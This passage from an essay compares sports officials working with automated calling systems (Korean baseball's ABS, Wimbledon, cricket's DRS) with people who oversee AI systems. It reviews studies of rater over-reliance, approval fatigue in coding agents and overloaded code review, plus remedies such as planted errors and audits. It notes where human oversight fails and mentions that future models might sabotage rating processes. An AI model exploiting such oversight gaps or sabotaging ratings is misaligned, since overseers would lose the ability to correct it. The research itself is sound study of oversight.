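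They also found that the result depended heavily on using 2023 as the baseline. On a standard measure of hitting, the stars declined by 22 points compared with 2023 alone, but by only six compared with 2022 and 2023 together, and the smaller decline could be due to chance. The lost favouritism would account for about two points. Most of the apparent decline may be because 2023 was an unusually good year for the stars.

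### The strike that an umpire announced as a ball

On 14 April 2024, in a game between the NC Dinos and the Samsung Lions, ABS judged a Dinos pitcher's fastball a strike, but the home-plate umpire, Moon Seong-hoon, announced a ball. The Dinos' dugout received ABS calls on a tablet, with a delay of 20 seconds to a minute because of slow stadium Wi-Fi (Bulley, 2024, *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*). By the time the Dinos' manager protested, the pitcher had thrown three more pitches.

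Three umpires met to discuss it, unaware that a broadcast microphone was picking them up. "We should tell people you heard 'ball,'" the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, told Moon, adding that this was their only way out. Lee then announced to the stadium that Moon had heard "ball", that the monitor showed a strike, and that the Dinos had appealed too late. The league later confirmed that the system had sent "strike". It's unclear whether Moon misheard the call, missed it or forgot to wait for it.

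The wrong call stood because teams had to appeal before the next pitch. The league fired Lee and suspended Moon and the third umpire, Chu Pyung-ho, for three months without pay, according to The Korea Times (2024). The league also gave every dugout an earpiece that receives the machine's calls at the same time as the umpire's earpiece, and let the official responsible for ABS at each game step in if the umpire announces a different call.

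### Passing on a call and correcting one

Moon had no right to judge the pitch, but his announcement still decided how it counted. In Collins's terms, he kept some of an umpire's power to make a call count but lost the judgement that was supposed to accompany it. He could turn the machine's correct call into a wrong one, but he had no authority to correct the machine's mistakes.

The chair umpire at Wimbledon has a little more power. He can make a call when the system fails to make one, but the rule the BBC quotes doesn't let him overrule a system call he believes is wrong. When the failure is obvious, as in Khachanov's match, a replay may be possible. If the system were 10 mm out on every ball, however, he would probably never notice, and the players couldn't make anyone check.

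Some errors would also be invisible from behind home plate. The Korean system sets the strike zone using the height it has on record for each batter. Cho and Lee worked out those heights from the tracking data and found that in 2024, 37% of them differed from the officially registered heights by more than 2 cm. The system's heights may well be more accurate. But if it listed a batter as 2 cm taller than he is, the top of his zone would be about 1 cm too high on every pitch, and only the people who maintain the list could fix it.

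Officials still have to run the match and deal with the system's failures. A chair umpire has to notice the failure, decide what he saw and explain his ruling to an angry player within seconds. He may need to do this only once in a tournament. Bainbridge's operators in process plants were in a similar position, since the more reliable the system became, the less practice they had at handling its failures.

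### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

The idea partly fits what happened to Helwerth. He hadn't switched off the tracking, and nobody had told him it was off, but he was the official Pavlyuchenkova and the television audience could see. The former champion Pat Cash called it "mind-boggling" that he hadn't made the call. The club kept the operator's identity private, blamed human error, and repeated its confidence in the ball tracking. Fendrich reports that Bolton said the system had worked "optimally".

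Helwerth did have some control, however, because the rules told him to make the call if he could. The club's position on him was mixed. Fendrich lists him among the people Bolton considered at fault, while Sridhar quotes her as saying he "acted entirely correctly". She said he was absent the next day because it was a scheduled rest day. The club also changed the system, which it might not have done if it had only wanted to blame an individual.

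The Korean case is almost the reverse of what Elish describes, because the machine was right and the umpires tried to blame it for their own mistake. Lee, who hadn't made the original error but had organised the cover-up, received the harshest punishment. Still, Moon's job exposed him to a version of Elish's problem. He had to answer publicly for every call without judging any of them, so he could lose his pay over a wrong announcement but gain little credit for a correct call.

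Elish's idea seems most useful for working out whether an official could have acted differently. Helwerth could have, though he lacked information that others should have given him. If a camera had drifted by a few millimetres, he could have done nothing, and blaming him would have been unfair.

Li complains more broadly that Wimbledon players had nobody to appeal to and that combining people with machines blurs responsibility. He is right that players had no formal challenge. But he also says that Wimbledon did not seem to offer a human override, which overlooks the umpire's power to make a call when the system fails to. Part of the trouble on Centre Court was that Helwerth had this power and didn't use it.

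### The case for full automation

The strongest reason to automate every call is consistency. In *Analyzing the Impact of the Automatic Ball Strike System in Professional Baseball*, Lee, Han and Ko (2024) used data from 2,515 Korean games and found that individual umpires called strike zones of different sizes and shapes. Those differences disappeared under ABS, as expected when one system makes every call, so pitchers no longer have to learn each umpire's habits.

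The differences between umpires may have been smaller than they looked, though. In Cho and Lee's data, the home-plate umpire's identity seemed to shift the chance of a strike on close pitches by about two percentage points (one standard deviation). But the identities of the other three umpires, who don't call pitches, seemed to shift it by 1.4 to 1.5 points. Much of the variation therefore came from chance or from conditions in particular games.

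Other inconsistencies were much larger. When a left-handed pitcher faced a left-handed batter, human umpires called strikes on only 22% of pitches just off the inside edge of the plate, compared with 32–43% in other match-ups. Under ABS, the rates were almost equal. Full automation also removed the effect of the count, but American umpires working under the challenge system still called a larger strike zone when the batter was ahead in the count.

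Few pitches land close enough to the edge of the strike zone for these differences to matter. Even for left-handers facing left-handers, the machine's zone would have added only about one strike per 23 plate appearances. The machine also introduced new differences. Human umpires had called nearly the same top edge for everyone, but the Korean zone rises with the batter's height, so tall batters now get more strikes called on high pitches. A league may think this is fairer, but adjusting the zone for height is a choice about the rule and has little to do with accuracy.

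The men's tennis tour made a similar argument for consistency between events, saying it wanted to "optimise accuracy and consistency across tournaments", according to The News International's *Wimbledon replaces line judges with electronic system*. Debbie Jevans, who chairs the All England Club, said that players had wanted the change, but some still doubted the results. Emma Raducanu called some of the calls "dodgy", and without challenges or replays she could not check whether she was right.

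Automation might also reduce arguments and abuse. Just over three weeks into the Korean league's first season with ABS, Bulley reported that calls had gone mostly unchallenged because it was hard to argue with a robot. In tennis, automation removes the line judges whom players might abuse. Serena Williams was fined $10,500 for shouting at one at the 2009 US Open. These are anecdotes, and a proper test would count disputes and abuse before and after the change.

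Players may also shift some of their anger to the officials who remain. Pavlyuchenkova had no line judge to blame for the missing call, so she told Helwerth, "You took the game away from me."

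## Do these findings carry over to people who oversee AI systems?

Like officials, people who oversee AI systems often take one case at a time and accept or reject it. Raters judge a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train the model towards answers people approve of. Engineers review AI-written code before it goes into a product, and scientists check experiments that AI has run. Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, approve actions or interrupt the agent when it goes wrong.

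People who oversee AI systems have a growing amount of work to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its new code, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of work may overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

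Some tasks are also difficult to oversee. AI is already more accurate at them than the people who rate it, so raters need help finding its mistakes. Researchers call using AI to help people supervise AI "scalable" or "amplified" oversight.

### Which kinds of help mislead raters?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had online workers check the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's model. An AI rater that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people.

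The AI rater's confidence scores showed where people could help. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. On the doubtful sentences, people who saw only its search results and quotations from its sources did better than unaided people when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better when it was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Showing a case for each side avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy.

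When people who had the search results and quotations decided the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Their effective authority was still small because they decided only 15% of the cases. The figures imply that the AI made about 125 of its 236 mistakes on the other 85%, which nobody would check under this arrangement.

When the researchers went back to the same pool of raters, individuals working without help had become more accurate, at 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone.

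*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 items. Many were closer to safety work, such as judging whether a model had lied or whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Unaided committees of three raters got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%, but people's mistakes became much more like the model's.

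An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), tested two suggested answers as a form of help on 122 items about which the AI was unsure. The table compares people's accuracy with and without help in the three studies. The first two rows cover only items on which the AI had low confidence.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% |
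| Two suggested answers (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*) | 43.5% → 60.9% | 19.3% → 24.6% |
| Up to three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Task split into parts (Shi and colleagues) | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

An overseer matters most when the AI is wrong, and in the last two rows people became about two fifths less able to correct it. The second row shows no such drop, but those people had been right only 19% of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Shi and colleagues' comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain some of the drop.

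The same study included detailed plans for agents, some of them unsafe. Unaided committees recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while committees with the two kinds of help recognised 81.2% and 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans rose with help, but this could be because people became more willing to call any plan safe. In safety work, missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

### Rare mistakes and a good record

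People who use AI agents have to stay alert for mistakes that rarely happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone does little to show that users are inattentive, since careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

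The company's experiment is more informative. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check rejected 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so adding their judgement to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers and the check disagreed about 806 dangerous commands, and the testers were right about only those six. The reasoning behind the deference formula implies that the human has almost no useful influence over this kind of decision.

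Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge would have predicted this decline, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The comparison also leaves out how often the testers and the check would each have refused a harmless command. But these weaknesses are unlikely to account for the gap of 75 percentage points between the testers and the check.

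Users are much more critical when Claude presents a plan, and they reject 39% of plans. A user knows what she wants built, while the model has to infer it. She resembles the child-protection workers who had heard the caller's allegation when the risk score had not taken it into account. But she may be less able than the model to predict what a particular command will do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour, with people typically making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of those about how to do it.

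Users seem to trust an agent more as it builds up a record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary instead of approving every step.

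That may be right, but many interruptions aren't about catching mistakes. By Claude's own classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start. Researchers would need sessions containing known mistakes, as in the experiment with the testers, to find out whether these people interrupt at the right moments.

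### More code than reviewers can read

AI can greatly increase the number of cases its overseers have to check, whereas automation doesn't give umpires more pitches to judge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the company was labelling about 90% of proposed code changes as AI-written. Engineers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

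The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers at this company probably lost influence mainly because they ran out of time, like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. They don't seem to have been overly impressed by the AI's record. After the order to double output, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same engineers, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. Most of the 239 software practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human ones.

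The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and people were examining less of the code. In their paper, He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects and later problems with maintaining the code.

Humans may review even less in public projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, received no review. AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

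Giving reviewers AI help may not relieve the pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most overloaded developers may have been the most likely to use it, which would hide some of the benefit.

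### Are overseers losing practice?

One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. It is uncertain whether people who stop writing code get worse at reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that developers who used an AI assistant in Anthropic's 52-person trial were weaker at reading code and finding faults in it, which are skills a reviewer needs. But the trial tested people learning something new, and an engineer with ten years' experience may keep those skills much longer.

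Google DeepMind's raters got better over time. They judged sentences themselves, often without help, so they practised the skill that the researchers later measured. An engineer who approves changes without reading them gets no such practice. A before-and-after test like Cho's with umpires would show whether reviewers' skill is declining.

### Where the comparison with officials breaks down

Tennis has a camera that can place a ball to within a few millimetres, but no comparable instrument can show that a piece of code is free of hidden faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, found that the best systems caught about a third of known defects. One product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. An engineer who judged it by the usefulness of its comments would trust it far too much.

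The lack of a trusted measurement makes erosion more worrying. A line judge who defers to Hawk-Eye usually gives up a worse judgement for a better one, but an engineer who relies on a weak AI reviewer may be giving up the better judgement. She may never find out, in which case she can't adjust as baseball umpires did after their calls were overturned. The danger is smaller where automatic tests can show whether the code works.

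Unlike a camera, an AI assistant can argue fluently for its answer, and in the Google DeepMind study, explanations that came with a wrong verdict misled people. Jain and colleagues also note that training on unreliable human ratings can reward answers that merely look good, and that future models might deliberately sabotage the rating process. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate, who proposes what suits him, was a poor model for Hawk-Eye because a camera has no aims, but he could be a good one for such a system. This too makes the erosion of authority more worrying. But a language model can also give its sources, which a person can check, and showing people the sources was the only kind of help that worked in the DeepMind study.

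Another difference is that in sport the machine checks the human, so a careless call may still be corrected. When a human is supposed to check the machine, a careless approval may be the last decision anyone makes about the output. If the approval is a rating used in training, it can also teach the model to repeat the mistake. Erosion of the overseer's authority therefore does more damage here than on a tennis court. But no crowd watches a machine reverse an overseer's decisions, so she has less reason to change her calls to avoid embarrassment, though she may still hesitate to hold up a colleague's work.

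Finally, an AI assistant may have the same faults as the system it is helping to check. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors matched, with 0 meaning no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The score was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, compared with 0.41 between human committees and a model.

Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a reviewer answering the same questions would also get 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about ten answers. With the human committee's error correlation of 0.41, they would both be wrong on 47. With the AI reviewer's correlation of 0.60, they would both be wrong on 64, or 17 more. An assistant built from the same model as the system might share even more of its mistakes. People who start to reproduce their assistant's judgement are therefore less likely to catch the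 mistakes that AI systems have in common.

### Can AI help extend an overseer's reach?

AI can also find problems that people miss. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes to its code and estimated that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its Claude website before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs. However, this was the company's own retrospective analysis, and it doesn't include the number of false alarms the engineers would have had to read.

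Scientists have had similar experiences. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Some were impressed that the AI had examined the code behind the papers. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out", and added that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

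The best evidence is still the Google DeepMind study, in which people and AI together reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers knew the right answers, and the people clearly contributed something the AI lacked. But the gain depended on a confidence score that reliably identified the doubtful cases. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human–AI pairings. Even with the best rule they found for choosing between the human and AI answers in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

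Anthropic's result with dangerous commands supports replacing human judgement on individual commands more than extending it. The company made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its plans in August 2026. When the check blocks an action, Claude Code usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which may be sensible if there are only a few.

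Handing over the small decisions could leave overseers more time for the larger ones, where they have more to add. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* were already shifting their attention towards design and intent. But it can be hard to judge a design without knowing how the parts work. Another Anthropic employee described realizing, on days when everything breaks, that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

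AI assistance that lets overseers check more can also make them more dependent on it. One of the experts assessing the reviews of scientific papers used Claude Code, another AI system, to check whether an AI reviewer's criticism was valid. That may well have been the quickest way, but if both systems misread a paper's code in the same way, their agreement will hide the mistake.

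## Which arrangements keep human judgement effective?

The simplest remedy is a law that puts a person in charge. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, welfare and policing. Other remedies change how the person works, for example by delaying the machine's answer or giving them fewer cases to review.

### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reverse that output in any particular case and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm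 a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

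Article 14 protects overseers' formal authority and requires suppliers to give them the means to use it, but it can't make them use it well. Anthropic's paid testers could refuse any command, yet 86% of them approved the dangerous one.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks oversight duties can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they require people to do something that, on the evidence, they can't do. The policies also legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise struggle to defend, because a person will supposedly catch its mistakes. When that person misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame her. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works,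 and that the public review both before an agency can go ahead.

The answer may depend largely on how the duty of oversight is worded. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and an agency might try to avoid that restriction by having someone click "approve". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 14 can protect people better because it demands effective oversight, even if the overseer doesn't take part in every decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports a similar position in draft guidelines from the European Commission, under which a high-risk system stays high-risk if the person added to it can't in fact overturn its output.

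Others accept much of Green's criticism but want to keep the overseer. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls oversight a necessary safeguard that currently rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats it as one of several layers of protection and stresses the need to evaluate whether it works. Some overseers clearly do help. For example, some child-protection workers investigated better when they could see an algorithm's assessment.

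These replies answer Green only if somebody checks whether the oversight works. Article 14 sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that overseers must catch, and choosing one would be hard where people disagree about what counts as wrong. A regulator could still ask for the test Green wants, in which the actual overseers work with the actual system.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

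An official who records her own judgement before she sees the machine's can't simply adopt it. Her employer can also see how often she changes her mind and whether she was right to. Football's rules already require referees to decide as if there were no video review.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this procedure in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't lengthen the task.

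Deciding first seems to have made these radiologists more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. The radiologists who read knee scans and seldom gave way to a more accurate machine may have had the same problem. Deciding first is therefore most useful when the official is about as accurate as the machine or has information it lacks. When the machine is much more accurate, she can make more errors by rejecting its good advice than she avoids by rejecting its bad advice.

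An organisation could limit that drawback by sending disagreements to a second person, without telling him which answer came from the machine. If the first person and the machine disagree on 79 cases in 1,000, as in the earlier example of a 99% accurate machine, these reviews would add roughly 8% to the number of cases people judge. The second person would not see cases in which the first person and the machine gave the same wrong answer.

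### Prompts that make people think

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer as soon as it appears. Depending on the design, people had to ask for the AI's suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait for it. The 199 participants were choosing ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates.

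Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI gave only a suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so a hospital that let its staff choose between designs might well end up with the least effective one.

Later results on accuracy are less encouraging. The radiologists in Fogliato's study resisted good advice as well as bad. In Google DeepMind's study, showing raters a case for each side didn't make them more accurate.

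Prompts can also become less effective with repetition. This seemed to happen with Claude Code's permission requests, as testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Interruptions probably work better if they are rare and come at decisions where the user has information the system lacks.

### Planted errors and audits

A reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may stop expecting one. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) studied visual searches like those of airport baggage screeners. People missed far more targets when 1–2% of images contained one than when half did. Their sensitivity had not changed, but they had raised their threshold for reporting a target and become quicker to decide that nothing was there. Brief practice sessions with many targets and full feedback corrected the threshold, and the correction lasted after targets became rare again.

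Planting known errors among real cases applies the same idea and also measures how many errors a reviewer catches. If a machine is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer sees about one real error in 1,000 cases, and her supervisor learns almost nothing from whether she catches it. Adding 19 planted errors raises the error rate to about 2% and gives the supervisor 20 errors to judge her by.

Planted errors take work to create, and if they look different from real ones, reviewers learn to look for the wrong things. Someone must also remove the ones reviewers miss before they do damage. The dangerous command Anthropic planted was harmless because it couldn't run, but an error planted in a patient's file could lead to the wrong treatment. Reviewers who become more inclined to see mistakes will also reject more good work. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures would make operators distrust the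 system, and planted errors carry the same risk, though telling reviewers that some errors are planted should help.

Audits can measure overseers' work without planted test cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often overseers reject outputs, why, and how long they spend on each review. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, so auditors should also read individual cases.

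Auditors also need to read cases in which the overseer agreed with the machine. An audit of overrides alone would show that the first caseworker in the earlier comparison rejected advice far more wisely than the second, but it would miss the wrong advice that each accepted. If an auditor randomly sampled 100 claims on which the first caseworker had followed the advice and 100 on which the second had, they would expect to find about three mistakes by the first and ten by the second.

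### Practice without the machine

Working unaided on some days may protect officials against the loss of skill that Cho found among umpires, but it exposes the public to more mistakes. Cho's figures imply about ten more a game when a minor-league umpire works without the machine. That may be tolerable in minor-league baseball, but the practice is harder to defend in a hospital if the software finds cancers that doctors miss.

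The timing may matter as well, since Triple-A umpires' accuracy dipped even though they went back to making their own calls every week.

Officials could practise on old cases with known answers. Their mistakes would harm nobody, and they could learn at once whether they were right. But this may not prepare them for the pressure of a real decision, and it takes time away from current cases.

### Showing evidence, or sending fewer cases

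A system can show the evidence it found but not its conclusion, so that the official has to reach her own. This prevents her from copying a wrong answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

Quotations from sources helped Google DeepMind's raters, but only until the raters became more accurate on their own. Hiding the machine's verdict also lowers accuracy if the machine is much more accurate than the person. Whoever selects the evidence still influences the person's judgement, as a video assistant referee does by choosing which replay the referee sees first.

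Another approach is to use people only where they are likely to improve the result. A Swedish trial, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each woman's risk, then two radiologists read each of the highest-risk mammograms and one read each of the rest. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052), while the number of readings fell by 44%.

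The radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images, so the improvement may not have come from how cases were divided. The trial kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, while Google DeepMind's arrangement left most sentences to the AI alone.

The main danger of this arrangement is that the AI can be confident and wrong. Checking a random 100 of the sentences it decided alone would have turned up about eight mistakes, enough to show that high confidence didn't guarantee a correct answer. The check wouldn't correct mistakes outside the sample, but it could lead the organisation to send more cases to people.

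### Cricket's "umpire's call"

Cricket limits the machine's power when its measurement is doubtful. The best example is leg before wicket (lbw). A batter is out lbw if the ball hits his leg or body when it would otherwise have hit the stumps, the three upright posts behind him. Where the ball bounced and where it hit him also matter. The umpire and the ball-tracking system both have to predict a path that the ball never took.

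In Test cricket, either side can ask for a review of the umpire's decision. Under an older International Cricket Council text, *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS) and Third Umpire*, the system compares the ball's projected position with a "wicket zone" bounded by the outside edges of the outer stumps. The result is "hitting" if the centre of the ball is inside the zone, "umpire's call" if the ball would touch the stumps but its centre is outside the zone, and "missing" otherwise. A "not out" decision changes only if the result is "hitting", and an "out" decision only if it is "missing".

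Suppose a ball bounces in line with the stumps and hits the batter's pad directly in front of them as he tries to play a shot. A cricket ball is about 72 mm across, so it will brush the outer stump if its centre passes less than 36 mm outside the stump's edge.

| Projected centre of the ball | Result | If the umpire gave "out" | If the umpire gave "not out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm inside the edge | Hitting | Out | Changed to out |
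| 20 mm outside the edge | Umpire's call | Out | Not out |
| 40 mm outside the edge | Missing | Changed to not out | Not out |

In the middle row, the umpire's judgement decides whether the batter is out. A similar rule applies to the umpire's judgement of where the ball hit the batter. Under the older text, a "not out" decision also stands if the ball struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps, even when the system predicts a hit, because a longer projection is less certain. A review that ends in "umpire's call" doesn't count towards the team's limit on unsuccessful reviews.

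The obvious objection is that two identical balls can have different results. Players may find it absurd that a batter stays in even though the screen shows the ball hitting the stumps. The Cricket Monthly reports that prominent players and commentators have long scorned the rule, many because they think it gives the umpire's decision too much weight.

The mathematics gives them some support, because the protected band is in the wrong place if judged only by accuracy. If the system's errors had a standard deviation of 10 mm, a ball whose centre was projected to pass 20 mm outside the edge of the stumps would have touched the stumps about 95% of the time, yet a "not out" decision would stand. The band is also lopsided. A ball projected to clip the stump by 1 mm is about as doubtful as one projected to miss it by 1 mm, but an "out" decision stands only in the first case.

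Accuracy was never the only purpose of cricket's "umpire's call" rule. When the ICC kept the rule in 2021, Anil Kumble, the former India captain who chaired the ICC's cricket committee, explained that reviews were meant to correct clear errors while preserving the umpire's role as decision-maker, and that the technology involved prediction (ESPNcricinfo's *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). Football's "clear and obvious error" standard has a similar aim, but it requires a person to judge what is clear, while cricket uses a measurement that everyone can see.

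The ICC has nevertheless reduced the umpire's protection. Before 2016, the zone ended at the middle of each outer stump, so a "not out" decision could stand even if the system showed the centre of the ball hitting the outer half of a stump. In 2016 the ICC moved the boundary to the stump's outside edge, and ESPNcricinfo's *New DRS rule for lbws is great news for bowlers* explained that this gave the fielding side a better chance of a reversal. With stumps about 36 mm wide, the protected band on each side shrank from about 54 mm to 36 mm. In 2021 the ICC also raised the top of the zone.

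A margin moves the cut-off but does not remove it. The Quint describes an lbw decision against England's Mark Wood in a match with India, shortly before the 2021 change. The umpire gave Wood out. The review reversed the decision because the ball was passing just too high, even though it seemed to touch one of the bails, the small pieces of wood on top of the stumps.

Hospitals or welfare offices could borrow the idea by letting a machine reverse a person's decision only when its answer clears an agreed margin. They would need to know how large the machine's errors are, which is easier for a ball's path than for a risk of reoffending. They would also need some reason to trust the person's judgement inside the margin, because if it is no better than chance there, the rule preserves the person's authority without making decisions more accurate.

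### Who has to give reasons?

Many organisations ask officials to explain a decision only when they override the machine. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from a recommendation, though two words were enough. Requiring a reason only for overrides can discourage careless ones, and the explanations may reveal faults in the machine, but the rule also makes it easier to agree than to override.

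Suppose a caseworker values a correct decision at 1 and would pay 0.2 to avoid writing an explanation. She disagrees with the machine about a claim and thinks her own answer is right with probability *p*. If only overrides require reasons, she will override when

*p* − 0.2 > 1 − *p*

which means she must be more than 60% sure. If she has to give reasons whichever way she decides, the cost is the same on both sides, and she overrides when she is more than 50% sure.

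Some experimental evidence supports holding people to account for the quality of their decisions, whether or not they followed the machine. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a laboratory task when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The researchers didn't compare requiring reasons only for overrides with requiring them for every decision, so the case for requiring them every time rests mainly on the incentives.

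At five minutes each, explaining the decisions on 1,000 claims would take the caseworker about 83 hours. If she recorded her opinion before seeing the machine's answer, she could explain only her decisions on the claims where the two initially disagreed, whether she kept her own answer or accepted the machine's. With 79 such claims, this would take under seven hours.

Requiring overseers to give reasons can become a formality. A judge who rejects a recommendation can write "flight risk", which explains little, and a caseworker can ask a language model to write a fluent justification for whatever she chose. To catch this, auditors would need to compare some of the explanations with the case files.

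### When to automate openly

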